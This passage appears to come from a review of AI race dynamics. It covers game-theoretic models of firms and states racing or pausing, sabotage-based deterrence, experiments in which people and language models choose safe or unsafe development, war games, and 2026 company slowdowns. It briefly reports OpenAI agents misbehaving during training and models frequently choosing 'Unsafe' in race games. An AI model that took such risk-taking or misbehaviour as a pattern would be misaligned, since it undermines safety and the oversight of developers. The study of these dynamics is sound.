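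Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is always at least as large, so faster safety never makes pacing harder to sustain. But faster safety doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. In the example, when *g* is 0.5, racing is an equilibrium if the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 per unit of distance. As *g* approaches 1, that limit falls towards α(*r* − α + β) = 4. If the hazard rises by 3 per unit of distance, two firms that expect each other to race will race even when safety advances almost as fast as they do.

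Safety work that reduces the danger of being above the threshold has the opposite effect on incentives. If *g* is 0.5 and research lowers a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.4, firms that could have paced with no risk now prefer to race, with a 33% chance of disaster in each time unit. Under the model, research that lets firms safely build more capable systems is therefore better than research that only reduces the danger above the threshold. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a better monitoring method might do both.

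In Gan's model, labs similarly lose part of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs keep their original speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the chance back up to 66%.

### More firms, and what remains unproved

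Fudenberg and Koh prove their results only for two firms. The result for low danger should hold for any number of similar firms, because it requires only that one firm can break away and that the others can't go faster than full speed. The threat of renewed racing probably also extends to more firms, because a firm that holds back while several others race has even less influence on the danger than it would against one rival. The cutoffs would depend on how several rivals' progress affects each firm's profit.

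The result for high danger is less certain to extend to more than two firms. With two firms, a sole leader can make everyone safe for a while by slowing down. If five firms are level and one slows down, the other four are still at the frontier. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh sketch an answer for the case where stopping is permanent and everyone sees it at once. The first firm to stop knows that the others will see it and that another will then stop, and so on down to the last firm, which also prefers to stop. They don't show that this chain holds when firms can start again or when they learn late that another has stopped.

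Gan does allow for more firms, but adding them makes delay harder to justify. With two labs, each will accept another month of delay only if it reduces total hazard by at least 0.050. That threshold rises to 0.083 with three labs and 0.106 with four. A single lab's example also has limited influence. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three almost stopped, it would fall to 6%.

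The number of labs also affects whether rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down or speeding up. With *N* labs, they slow down only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab has at stake apart from the prize. This is always true with two labs, but with five the prize has to be more than 15 times that stake. The labs in Gan's model choose their research share only once, so they can't threaten to resume racing, and the model may therefore understate how much restraint several labs could sustain.

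Leaks between firms, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out, would probably help pacing survive a deployment lag. Copying released models wouldn't be enough, because a rival that has been pacing is already more capable than the newest model it can see. But if leaks of internal work let the rival catch up as soon as it noticed the cheating, the longest lag at which pacing survives would rise from 0.09 to about 0.3 at a hazard of 0.6, and from 0.61 to about 1.1 at 0.9. Leaks would also change the rest of the pacing model, since firms that can copy have less reason to develop anything themselves.

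The model also assumes that safety progress doesn't depend on the firms. Real developers do much of the safety research, and each may prefer to leave it to its rivals. If they all underinvest, *g* falls and both cutoffs rise, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

The most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows the hazard and the threshold. Real companies disagree about both, and the least worried one may decide the outcome. Suppose each firm has an independent 10% chance of believing that the hazard is below 0.5 when it is actually higher. The chance that every firm sees a reason to pace is then 81% with two firms and 59% with five.

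Mistakes about rivals' behavior would cause similar trouble, because if firms threaten to race forever in response to cheating, one false alarm would end the slowdown permanently. If each firm has a 5% chance each year of appearing to cheat when it hasn't, two firms have a 60% chance of getting through five years without a false alarm, and five firms have a 28% chance. A more forgiving response, such as racing for a limited time, would reduce the damage but also deter cheating less.

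## Models of two rival states: racing, pausing and threatening sabotage

A government can restrain its own companies, but no higher authority can restrain the United States or China, and each could attack the other's data centers as well as try to build more of its own. Recent models of a race between two such states reach different results on whether fear of disaster could stop it, mainly because they differ on what a state gains by being careful when its rival is already racing.

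To compare the models, suppose reaching very powerful AI first is worth 100 to a state and coming second is worth nothing. Two equal states each come first half the time if they make the same choice. If only one races, it comes first 82% of the time. Racing brings a 15% chance of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by *H*, which we set at 100, 300 or 1,000.

### A choice made before the race

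Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, model two countries that choose between baseline and accelerated development without knowing each other's choice. Exactly one of them then develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). It gets *A* and the other gets the smaller amount *B*. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below 1/2. If either accelerates, both pay *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are:

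| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerated** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c*. If its rival accelerates, it loses *c* whatever it does, so it always does better to accelerate too. When the gain against a careful rival is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. When *c* is larger, both being careful is also an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt.

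In the example, the gain is 0.32 × 100, or 32, and *c* is 15% of *H*. At *H* = 100, *c* is 15 and both countries race. At *H* = 300, *c* is 45 and they can cooperate if they trust each other. Racing remains an equilibrium however large *H* gets, but a bigger disaster reduces the trust they need. A country does better to be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will also be careful is above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, which is 71% at *H* = 300 and 21% at *H* = 1,000.

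Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, with ordinary returns from AI in every round before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI arrives in each round with probability *a*, and a country earns *r* more per round from mutual care than from accelerating alone. If countries stick to one plan throughout, mutual care is stable when

*r* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*].

At *H* = 100 the second bracket is 17, so care has to yield 1.9 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 17 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems closer. Like the firms in the pacing model, countries can also threaten to race forever after a breach, but only if they can detect one.

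### A race already under way

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts at a later point, when either of two states could deploy AGI and each has to decide whether to go first. The system is worth *V* and works safely with probability π. Deploying it costs *I*, and the state that comes second gets a share *S* of the value. With *H* again as the cost of a disaster to each state, the payoffs are:

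- Going first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*H* − *I*
- Coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*H*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state goes first if *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). But it expects to gain from deploying only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*H*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys AGI despite expecting to lose. A worse disaster raises only the upper limit, so it widens the region without deterring either state.

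In the example, let *S* be 0 and *I* be 10. At *H* = 1,000, going first is worth 85 − 150 − 10, or −75, and coming second is worth −150. Each state therefore tries to go first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. At *H* = 300, going first is worth 30, but the other state expects to lose 45, so the two together still expect to lose 15.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a rival left to go first would deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival instead did enough safety work to halve the risk from 15% to 7.5%, coming second would also be worth −75, and there would be no reason to hurry. Under Tan's formula for safety progress, reaching 92.5% safety takes about 37% more research time than reaching 85%.

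States may well believe the opposite about their rivals. If a state thinks its own system is 85% safe and its rival's only 80%, going first is worth an extra 0.05*H*, or 50 at *H* = 1,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it gives the most worried states the strongest reason to hurry.

Tan's remedies would change the payoffs. A regulator could make a developer post a deposit that it forfeits by deploying an uncertified system, but the deposit would have to be 2*H* to match the full social cost, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much. States could also share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 44% of it would remove the advantage of going first. Both remedies need an enforcer, which two superpowers may not have.

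### When holding back serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead of the other and ask when each would "pause". The word is slightly misleading because a pausing state can still win. It has a safety level of 1, compared with 0.85 for a racing state. The model therefore compares careful and reckless development more than it represents a moratorium. The racing state's 15% risk is based on surveys of AI researchers, which are a rough basis because they asked about several different kinds of bad outcome.

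If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures how much chance affects the result. Racing while the rival pauses adds 0.15 to a state's lead. If the states are otherwise evenly matched and σ = 0.1, the racer wins 82% of the time, the figure used in the example.

A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Let *C* be the cost of a disaster as a multiple of a safe win, and *P* the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state does better to pause

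- against a pausing rival if *C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ))(1 − *P*) − 1
- against a racing rival if *C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

For the equal states in the example, these limits are 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between the two limits, the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which can't happen in the other two models.

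### Why the verdicts differ

| Cost of a disaster (*H*) | Abraham and colleagues | Tan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Both race | Each tries to go first, expecting +60 | Both race |
| 300 | Racing and care are both stable | Each tries to go first, expecting +30 | Racing and pausing are both stable |
| 1,000 | Racing and care are both stable | Each tries to go first, expecting −75 | Both pause |

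The models disagree most clearly in the bottom row, where the rival is already racing. Racing is the better response in the RAND model, worth −100 against −132 for care, but care is better with Roussel and colleagues' payoffs, worth −104 against about −108 for racing.

In the RAND model, both countries face the danger as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful one wins. In Roussel and colleagues' model, as in the 2013 race model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a careful state prevents one whenever it wins. The RAND assumption fits simultaneous training runs better. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might carry on, which would change their results.

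Tan says his result differs from RAND's because RAND's countries choose before the race begins, while his are already in it. His comparison is equivalent to looking only at the right-hand column of RAND's table, where the rival accelerates and *c* makes no difference. His result therefore shows that fear of disaster can't stop a race once each state is sure the other is about to deploy, not that it can never stop one. This gives states a good reason to reach an understanding before that point.

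### The inputs that decide the answer

The table uses Roussel and colleagues' formulas to show how much each input affects the lowest *C* at which a state would pause. Unless otherwise noted, the states are equal, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Situation | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
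| State is ahead by 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| State is behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Luck makes a large difference because it reduces what a state can gain by cutting corners. Someone always builds superintelligence in Roussel and colleagues' model, so "luck" describes σ better than their own description, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. They also expect states to be more willing to pause when they are unsure of the gap between them. The 2013 race model only partly supports this, because hiding capabilities made that race more dangerous when enmity was low.

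A gap between the two states makes the leader much more willing to pause and the laggard much less willing. If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6 and the gap is 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

When two states disagree about the cost of a disaster, *C*, the less worried one can lead both to race. Suppose two equal states put *C* at 1 and 3. The less worried state races whatever its rival does, and the rival then does better to race as well. This holds until the rival's estimate rises above 8.9.

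Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite polls, the AI safety institutes that governments had set up by 2024, and the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which had over 30,000 signatures. This is fairly weak evidence about the states that matter most. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has since announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

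### Deterrence by sabotage

States can also disable a rival's project, which none of these models includes. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of such sabotage. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate MAIM's premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

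Under the proposal, each state first watches its rival's AI projects by spying and by tracking outward signs such as new data centers. It then makes clear what it won't tolerate, above all an attempt to gain lasting dominance through superintelligence. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the state starts with covert interference, then moves to open cyberattacks, with physical strikes on data centers as a last resort. As with nuclear weapons, the threat is meant to deter the rival so that no attack is needed.

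In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so the harm from war is a reason not to strike first. In Tan's model of an AGI race, waiting gives no such protection. The threat of sabotage would restore some of the reason to wait, because only a state that races would suffer it. It would work like the liability payment but wouldn't need a regulator.

The threat of sabotage is more likely to work early. In the RAND version of the example with *H* = 100, accelerating gains a country 17, so an expected loss of more than 17 would deter it. Once Tan's states are ready to deploy, going first is worth 75 more than coming second, so the expected loss would have to exceed 75.

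A threat also has to be believable. In the same RAND version, a careful country that lets its rival accelerate expects a payoff of only 3. If sabotage would return both countries to their starting position, where each expects 50, it is worth carrying out unless the attacker would lose more than 47 by doing so. The expected loss from a serious risk of nuclear war could easily be larger than that.

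In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* adapted the idea. In this scenario, offered as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each side deliberately makes its computing easy for the other to disable, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, nearly all American data centers would move to Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centers would move to Canada.

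This arrangement is central to the plan because it addresses what Forethought calls "dry tinder". If chips pile up while the agreement holds AI back and the agreement then collapses, the race resumes with far more computing than it would otherwise have had. That adds little risk if the ordinary path is already 99% likely to end in extinction, but it could make things much worse if the risk is 10% and a shortage of computing would have prevented runaway progress. If each side can shut down the other's chips when the deal fails, less computing is left for the race.

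### Objections to deterrence, and the replies

A state has to detect a rival's project before it can threaten to sabotage it. The rival might hide a training run or spread one across many ordinary-looking sites, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. The lower the chance of detection, the larger the penalty needed to deter an attempt. Suppose the RAND country with 17 to gain knows that if it is caught, its rival will stop it and both will return to where they started. If the rival catches half of all attempts, an additional penalty of 17 when caught is enough to deter the country. If the rival catches only one in five, the penalty has to be 68.

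Supporters of the AI Futures Project's plan reply that very little computing power could stay hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips from the size of the sites and the makers' sales records. It also estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan adds that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, the secret project would match those labs' pre-deal level in about three years, still short of superintelligence. Algorithms might improve more slowly under the deal, but the ten-year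 estimate depends on keeping research slow as well as finding the chips. Deterrence without a deal is even harder, because neither side has to declare its chips.

Another objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. Companies already use AI to help build its successors, and there is no obvious point at which this becomes a bid for dominance. A vague line can still deter, because a cautious state will stay far from it, but two states that interpret it differently could end up in a crisis neither wanted. The AI Futures Project's plan addresses this by setting an explicit ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.

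Someone would still have to decide when to raise the ceiling and whether a suspicious event was a breach. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives each side the power to destroy but no procedure for settling these questions. A defender of the plan concedes in a reply that countries would have to "muddle through" case by case, but argues that this would still be a significant improvement on the present. That is probably true if the two sides have time to talk, but it is less reassuring if they have to judge an alarm within hours.

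The most serious worry is war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centers that appear harmless. That makes the threat less believable, but they don't rule out an attack, because a state might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that deliberately vulnerable data centers invite seizure, sabotage or destruction during a false alarm. The owner of a vulnerable data center faces pressure to use it before losing it, whereas the owner of nuclear submarines can wait, because they can survive a first strike and retaliate later.

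Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project with or without a doctrine, and that stabilizing measures can turn this temptation into deterrence. Putting data centers far from cities, for example, would make an attack less deadly. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* proposes the opposite, making AI systems harder to disable. That would reduce the temptation to strike first but also weaken deterrence, because a state with a well-protected project has less to fear if it races.

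Deterrence also gets more complicated with more states. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that any one state will mistakenly attack any given rival. With two states, the yearly chance of a mistaken attack is 2%. With five, there are 20 possible pairs of attacker and target, and the chance is 18%. The victim may also not know which state attacked it. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* nevertheless proposes extending MAIM to many states, partly because a victory by either superpower would threaten all the others. Cheating is also harder when more states are watching. If each has a one-in-five chance of detecting a secret project, the chance that at least one of four will detect it is 59%. But smaller states may not accept the role that others assign them, and Friedman complains that the AI Futures Project treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations.

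### The case for keeping a lead

Many people in Washington think that the United States should race and win. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that superintelligence could give whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage, and that American labs are too exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage to be left as they are. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing on safety grounds. In Rendall and colleagues' account of his argument, a country with a comfortable lead can use part of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

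Roussel and colleagues' formulas partly support this argument. With *C* = 3 and σ = 0.1, a state that is 0.2 ahead will pause even though its rival races, and the chance of disaster is 5.7%, compared with 15% if two equal states race. With a lead of 0.4, the chance falls to 1.1%. But two equal states could also both pause, which carries no risk. A lead of 0.2 is therefore safer than equality only if the chance that equal states would both pause is below about 62%.

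The calculation takes the lead as given, but reaching a larger lead may itself require years of racing. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack first and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm it with acceptable losses. They also doubt that the present administration would use a lead to improve safety, and they warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

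Protecting a lead also conflicts with deterrence. MAIM works only if states can monitor each other's projects, and tighter security at American labs would make China less certain about their progress. If *America's Superintelligence Project* is right that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, the American lead is less secure than it looks, but China also has less reason to panic because it can see what the labs are doing.

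### How talk of a race weakens safety rules

Abiri focuses more on how the idea of a race affects domestic policy than on who wins. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule could.

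Abiri disputes that leads last, and also argues that rules needn't slow innovation much and that removing them makes a country less secure. Without screening of DNA orders or checks on what models can do, for example, small groups could find it easier to make biological weapons. The security argument is stronger than the one about innovation, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. The effects of a rule that made cars cleaner may be a poor guide to the effects of one that delays a training run by three months.

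The race may also be partly imaginary. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. They note that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful H200 chips to China. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, though Alibaba's ambitions may not be the Chinese government's.

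A false belief that a rival is racing could still start a race. In the RAND version of the example with *H* = 300, a country does better by being careful only if it is at least 71% confident that its rival will be careful too. Officials who repeatedly hear that China is racing may become less confident than that, and if Chinese officials see them accelerate, they will have good reason to do the same.

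## Experimental races: how people and language models choose between speed and safety

In the formal models, developers and states work out their best choice and then make it. Nobody can test this assumption with a controlled experiment on real AI companies, so researchers have studied paid volunteers, language models, and war games played largely by people who know the field.

### People in a two-player race

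Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company developing a technology, in a race against another participant's company:

1. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5.
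2. Both earn points for the round. Two Safe choices pay 1 point each, and two Unsafe choices pay 2 each. If the choices differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player gets 0.6.
3. Each player then sees what the other chose and how the race stands.
4. After the fifth round and every later one, the race ends with probability 0.2. The expected length is 5 + 1/0.2 − 1, or nine rounds.
5. The player with more progress wins 100 points. Players who tie get 50 each.
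6. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance is a fixed cap multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The cap was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Unsafe development therefore earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. The penalty for it comes only at the end, and never applies to a player who loses the race.

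In a nine-round race with the 90% cap, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect only 6.8. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback, and so expects 99 points. If the rival also chooses Unsafe once, the two draw level and each expects 54. Even under the highest cap, then, players have a strong incentive to take a little risk and a good reason to respond when a rival does.

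From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time with the 10% cap and 56% of the time with each of the two higher caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, to predict their choices.

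The 10% group's higher rate is weak evidence that people respond to risk at all. The researchers added that group later, and South Africans made up 69% of it but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age and sex and accounts for the pairing of players.

The rival's behavior was a much better predictor. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

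The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these findings about rivals and position as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole race up to that point. A cleaner test would pair people with a rival whose moves the experimenters program.

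The 100-point prize was worth £2, and participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. Executives have far more to win and to lose, and it isn't obvious whether that would make them more or less cautious. A more serious difference is that the players knew the exact risk, and a setback hurt only the player who took it. Real developers dispute the size of the risk, and in both the 2013 race model and the 2026 pacing model, a disaster harms everyone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much danger a developer would accept.

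The experiment suggests that people tend to match a rival they can see, which could help restraint spread as well as recklessness. But these players had nearly perfect information about each other and still chose Unsafe most of the time, so transparency probably isn't enough to produce restraint when the rewards for cutting corners are this high.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put seven language models into the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe, with the human results for comparison. The first column of figures covers the first five rounds, and the others cover the whole race (from the second round on for people).

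| Player | First five rounds, all caps | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | nearly 100% | – | nearly 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 56% | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

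Claude Opus 5 and the Gemini models responded to the cap much more strongly than people did. For comparison, Pham and colleagues rebuilt a model from the human study that assumes players copy whichever strategies earn more. It predicts Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time as the cap rises. People's choices were far from that pattern, and Fernández Domingos and Han matched them better only by assuming that players copy success weakly and often act at random.

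GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human average, but its choices followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each group's choices to see which facts about the race best predicted the next choice. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, whose choices were hard to predict from any of the facts. For GPT-5-nano, the gap in the race was the best predictor. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people in the weight of the rival's last move, at 51%, although it chose Unsafe far less often than they did.

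People also varied much more than repeated runs of one model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns of play, people used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used two. A simulation that uses the same model for every player would therefore miss the occasional reckless person, who may matter most if rivals copy what they see.

A single sentence in the prompt could affect a model's choices more than everything else. Telling a model that its company's executive had the highest appetite for risk, instead of the lowest, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. A model's choices in this game may therefore reflect its instructions more than any settled attitude to safety.

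We also can't assume that the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Stronger models may do much better, but the study did not run a comparable test on the seven.

### Races with three to five companies

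Pham and colleagues then extended the race to as many as five companies. They used only two small OpenAI models and ran only ten races for each combination of model, cap and group size.

| Share of Unsafe choices | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano was far more reckless in these races than in the two-player race, but the two sets of races weren't matched, so the extra rivals may not be the reason.

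The payoffs also make the comparison harder, because adding companies lowers everyone's earnings as well as increasing competition. If *k* of *N* companies choose Safe and *D* = *k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*), each Safe company earns 4/*D* − 1 for the round and each Unsafe one earns 6/*D*. When everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 point with two companies, nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. A fairer test would keep the payoff for all choosing Safe the same regardless of the number of companies. Until someone runs one, these results neither support nor undermine the formal models' prediction that more rivals usually mean more risk.

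With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when it was last. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But among copies told to like risk, the leaders chose Unsafe more often than those behind, possibly because choosing Unsafe had put them in the lead.

### Advice in one-off dilemmas

A language model could also influence a race by advising the people in it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as advisers in 1,535 invented dilemmas about AI risks. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating.

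Each dilemma has the structure of a simple two-player game. Across all the dilemmas, the models chose the option with the best combined outcome for both players 61% of the time. In prisoner's dilemmas they did so 47% of the time on average, with rates of 98% for Claude Opus 4.5, 59% for GPT-5.2, 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for their successors.

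If the models had simply calculated what served their client, they would have recommended cooperation more often in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, but five of the 15 did the opposite. Presentation also affected their choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models chose the selfish option 91% of the time. An official who described a rivalry as a table of payoffs might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who described what could go wrong.

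Cobben and colleagues also found that adding a trusted mediator, who privately recommends a move to each side, raised the share of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points in tests on six models. Finding a mediator whom Washington and Beijing would both trust is much harder than writing one into a prompt. But in games of chicken, where both sides do worst if neither gives way, binding contracts raised the rate of this worst outcome from 6% to 38%, because models that expected the other side to yield often pressed on.

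Each side moves only once in the dilemmas, so they can't show whether a language model would return to caution after a rival did, which the pacing model requires.

### War games with people from the field

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which four teams, usually playing the United States, China and two technology companies, compete to develop extremely powerful AI. Each turn covers two years. Teams choose policies and research projects, some of them in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

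The players resembled the real decision-makers more than Prolific's volunteers did. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and four games were for AI companies. Still, few if any players had ever had to decide whether to release a dangerous system.

Several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the final turn. Each system then needed its own dice roll for safety, and a single failure prevented a good ending. Companies typically urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing, much as deterrence by sabotage would predict. Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party secretly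 broke the agreement.

We can't turn "often" and "usually" into rates because the findings are the recollections of three facilitators, and written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built some of the race into the rules. In the game, companies pull ahead unless governments act early, and progress is deliberately faster than the designers expected in reality.

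In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the chance to delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players were worried about AI risk in real life. Part of the reason may be that the game was about to end. A team that waited on the last turn might have had no later chance to win, and its players faced no real harm if they deployed and the dice roll went badly. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided a known last round by ending their races at random, and real developers don't face one either.

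Some teams paused before anyone had reached the most powerful systems, and their games often ended better, though the facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

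## The 2026 attempt by US companies to slow down

American AI companies have been promising since 2018 to hold back under certain conditions, and in 2026 two of them did. OpenAI interrupted training twice after its agents misbehaved, and Anthropic put off its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks. No law or agreement required either company to do this. By early December there was no public sign that any rival would match Anthropic's delay.

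### Promises made before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If a runner-up joined the leader, neither would have a reason to cut corners. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is close enough and shares its values, and it has never publicly invoked the clause. The charter also assumes one clear leader. It gives no guidance for a race in which several developers are weeks or months apart and each thinks it is close to AGI.

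In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it called for a government moratorium if the developers didn't agree quickly. No leading developer paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same year.

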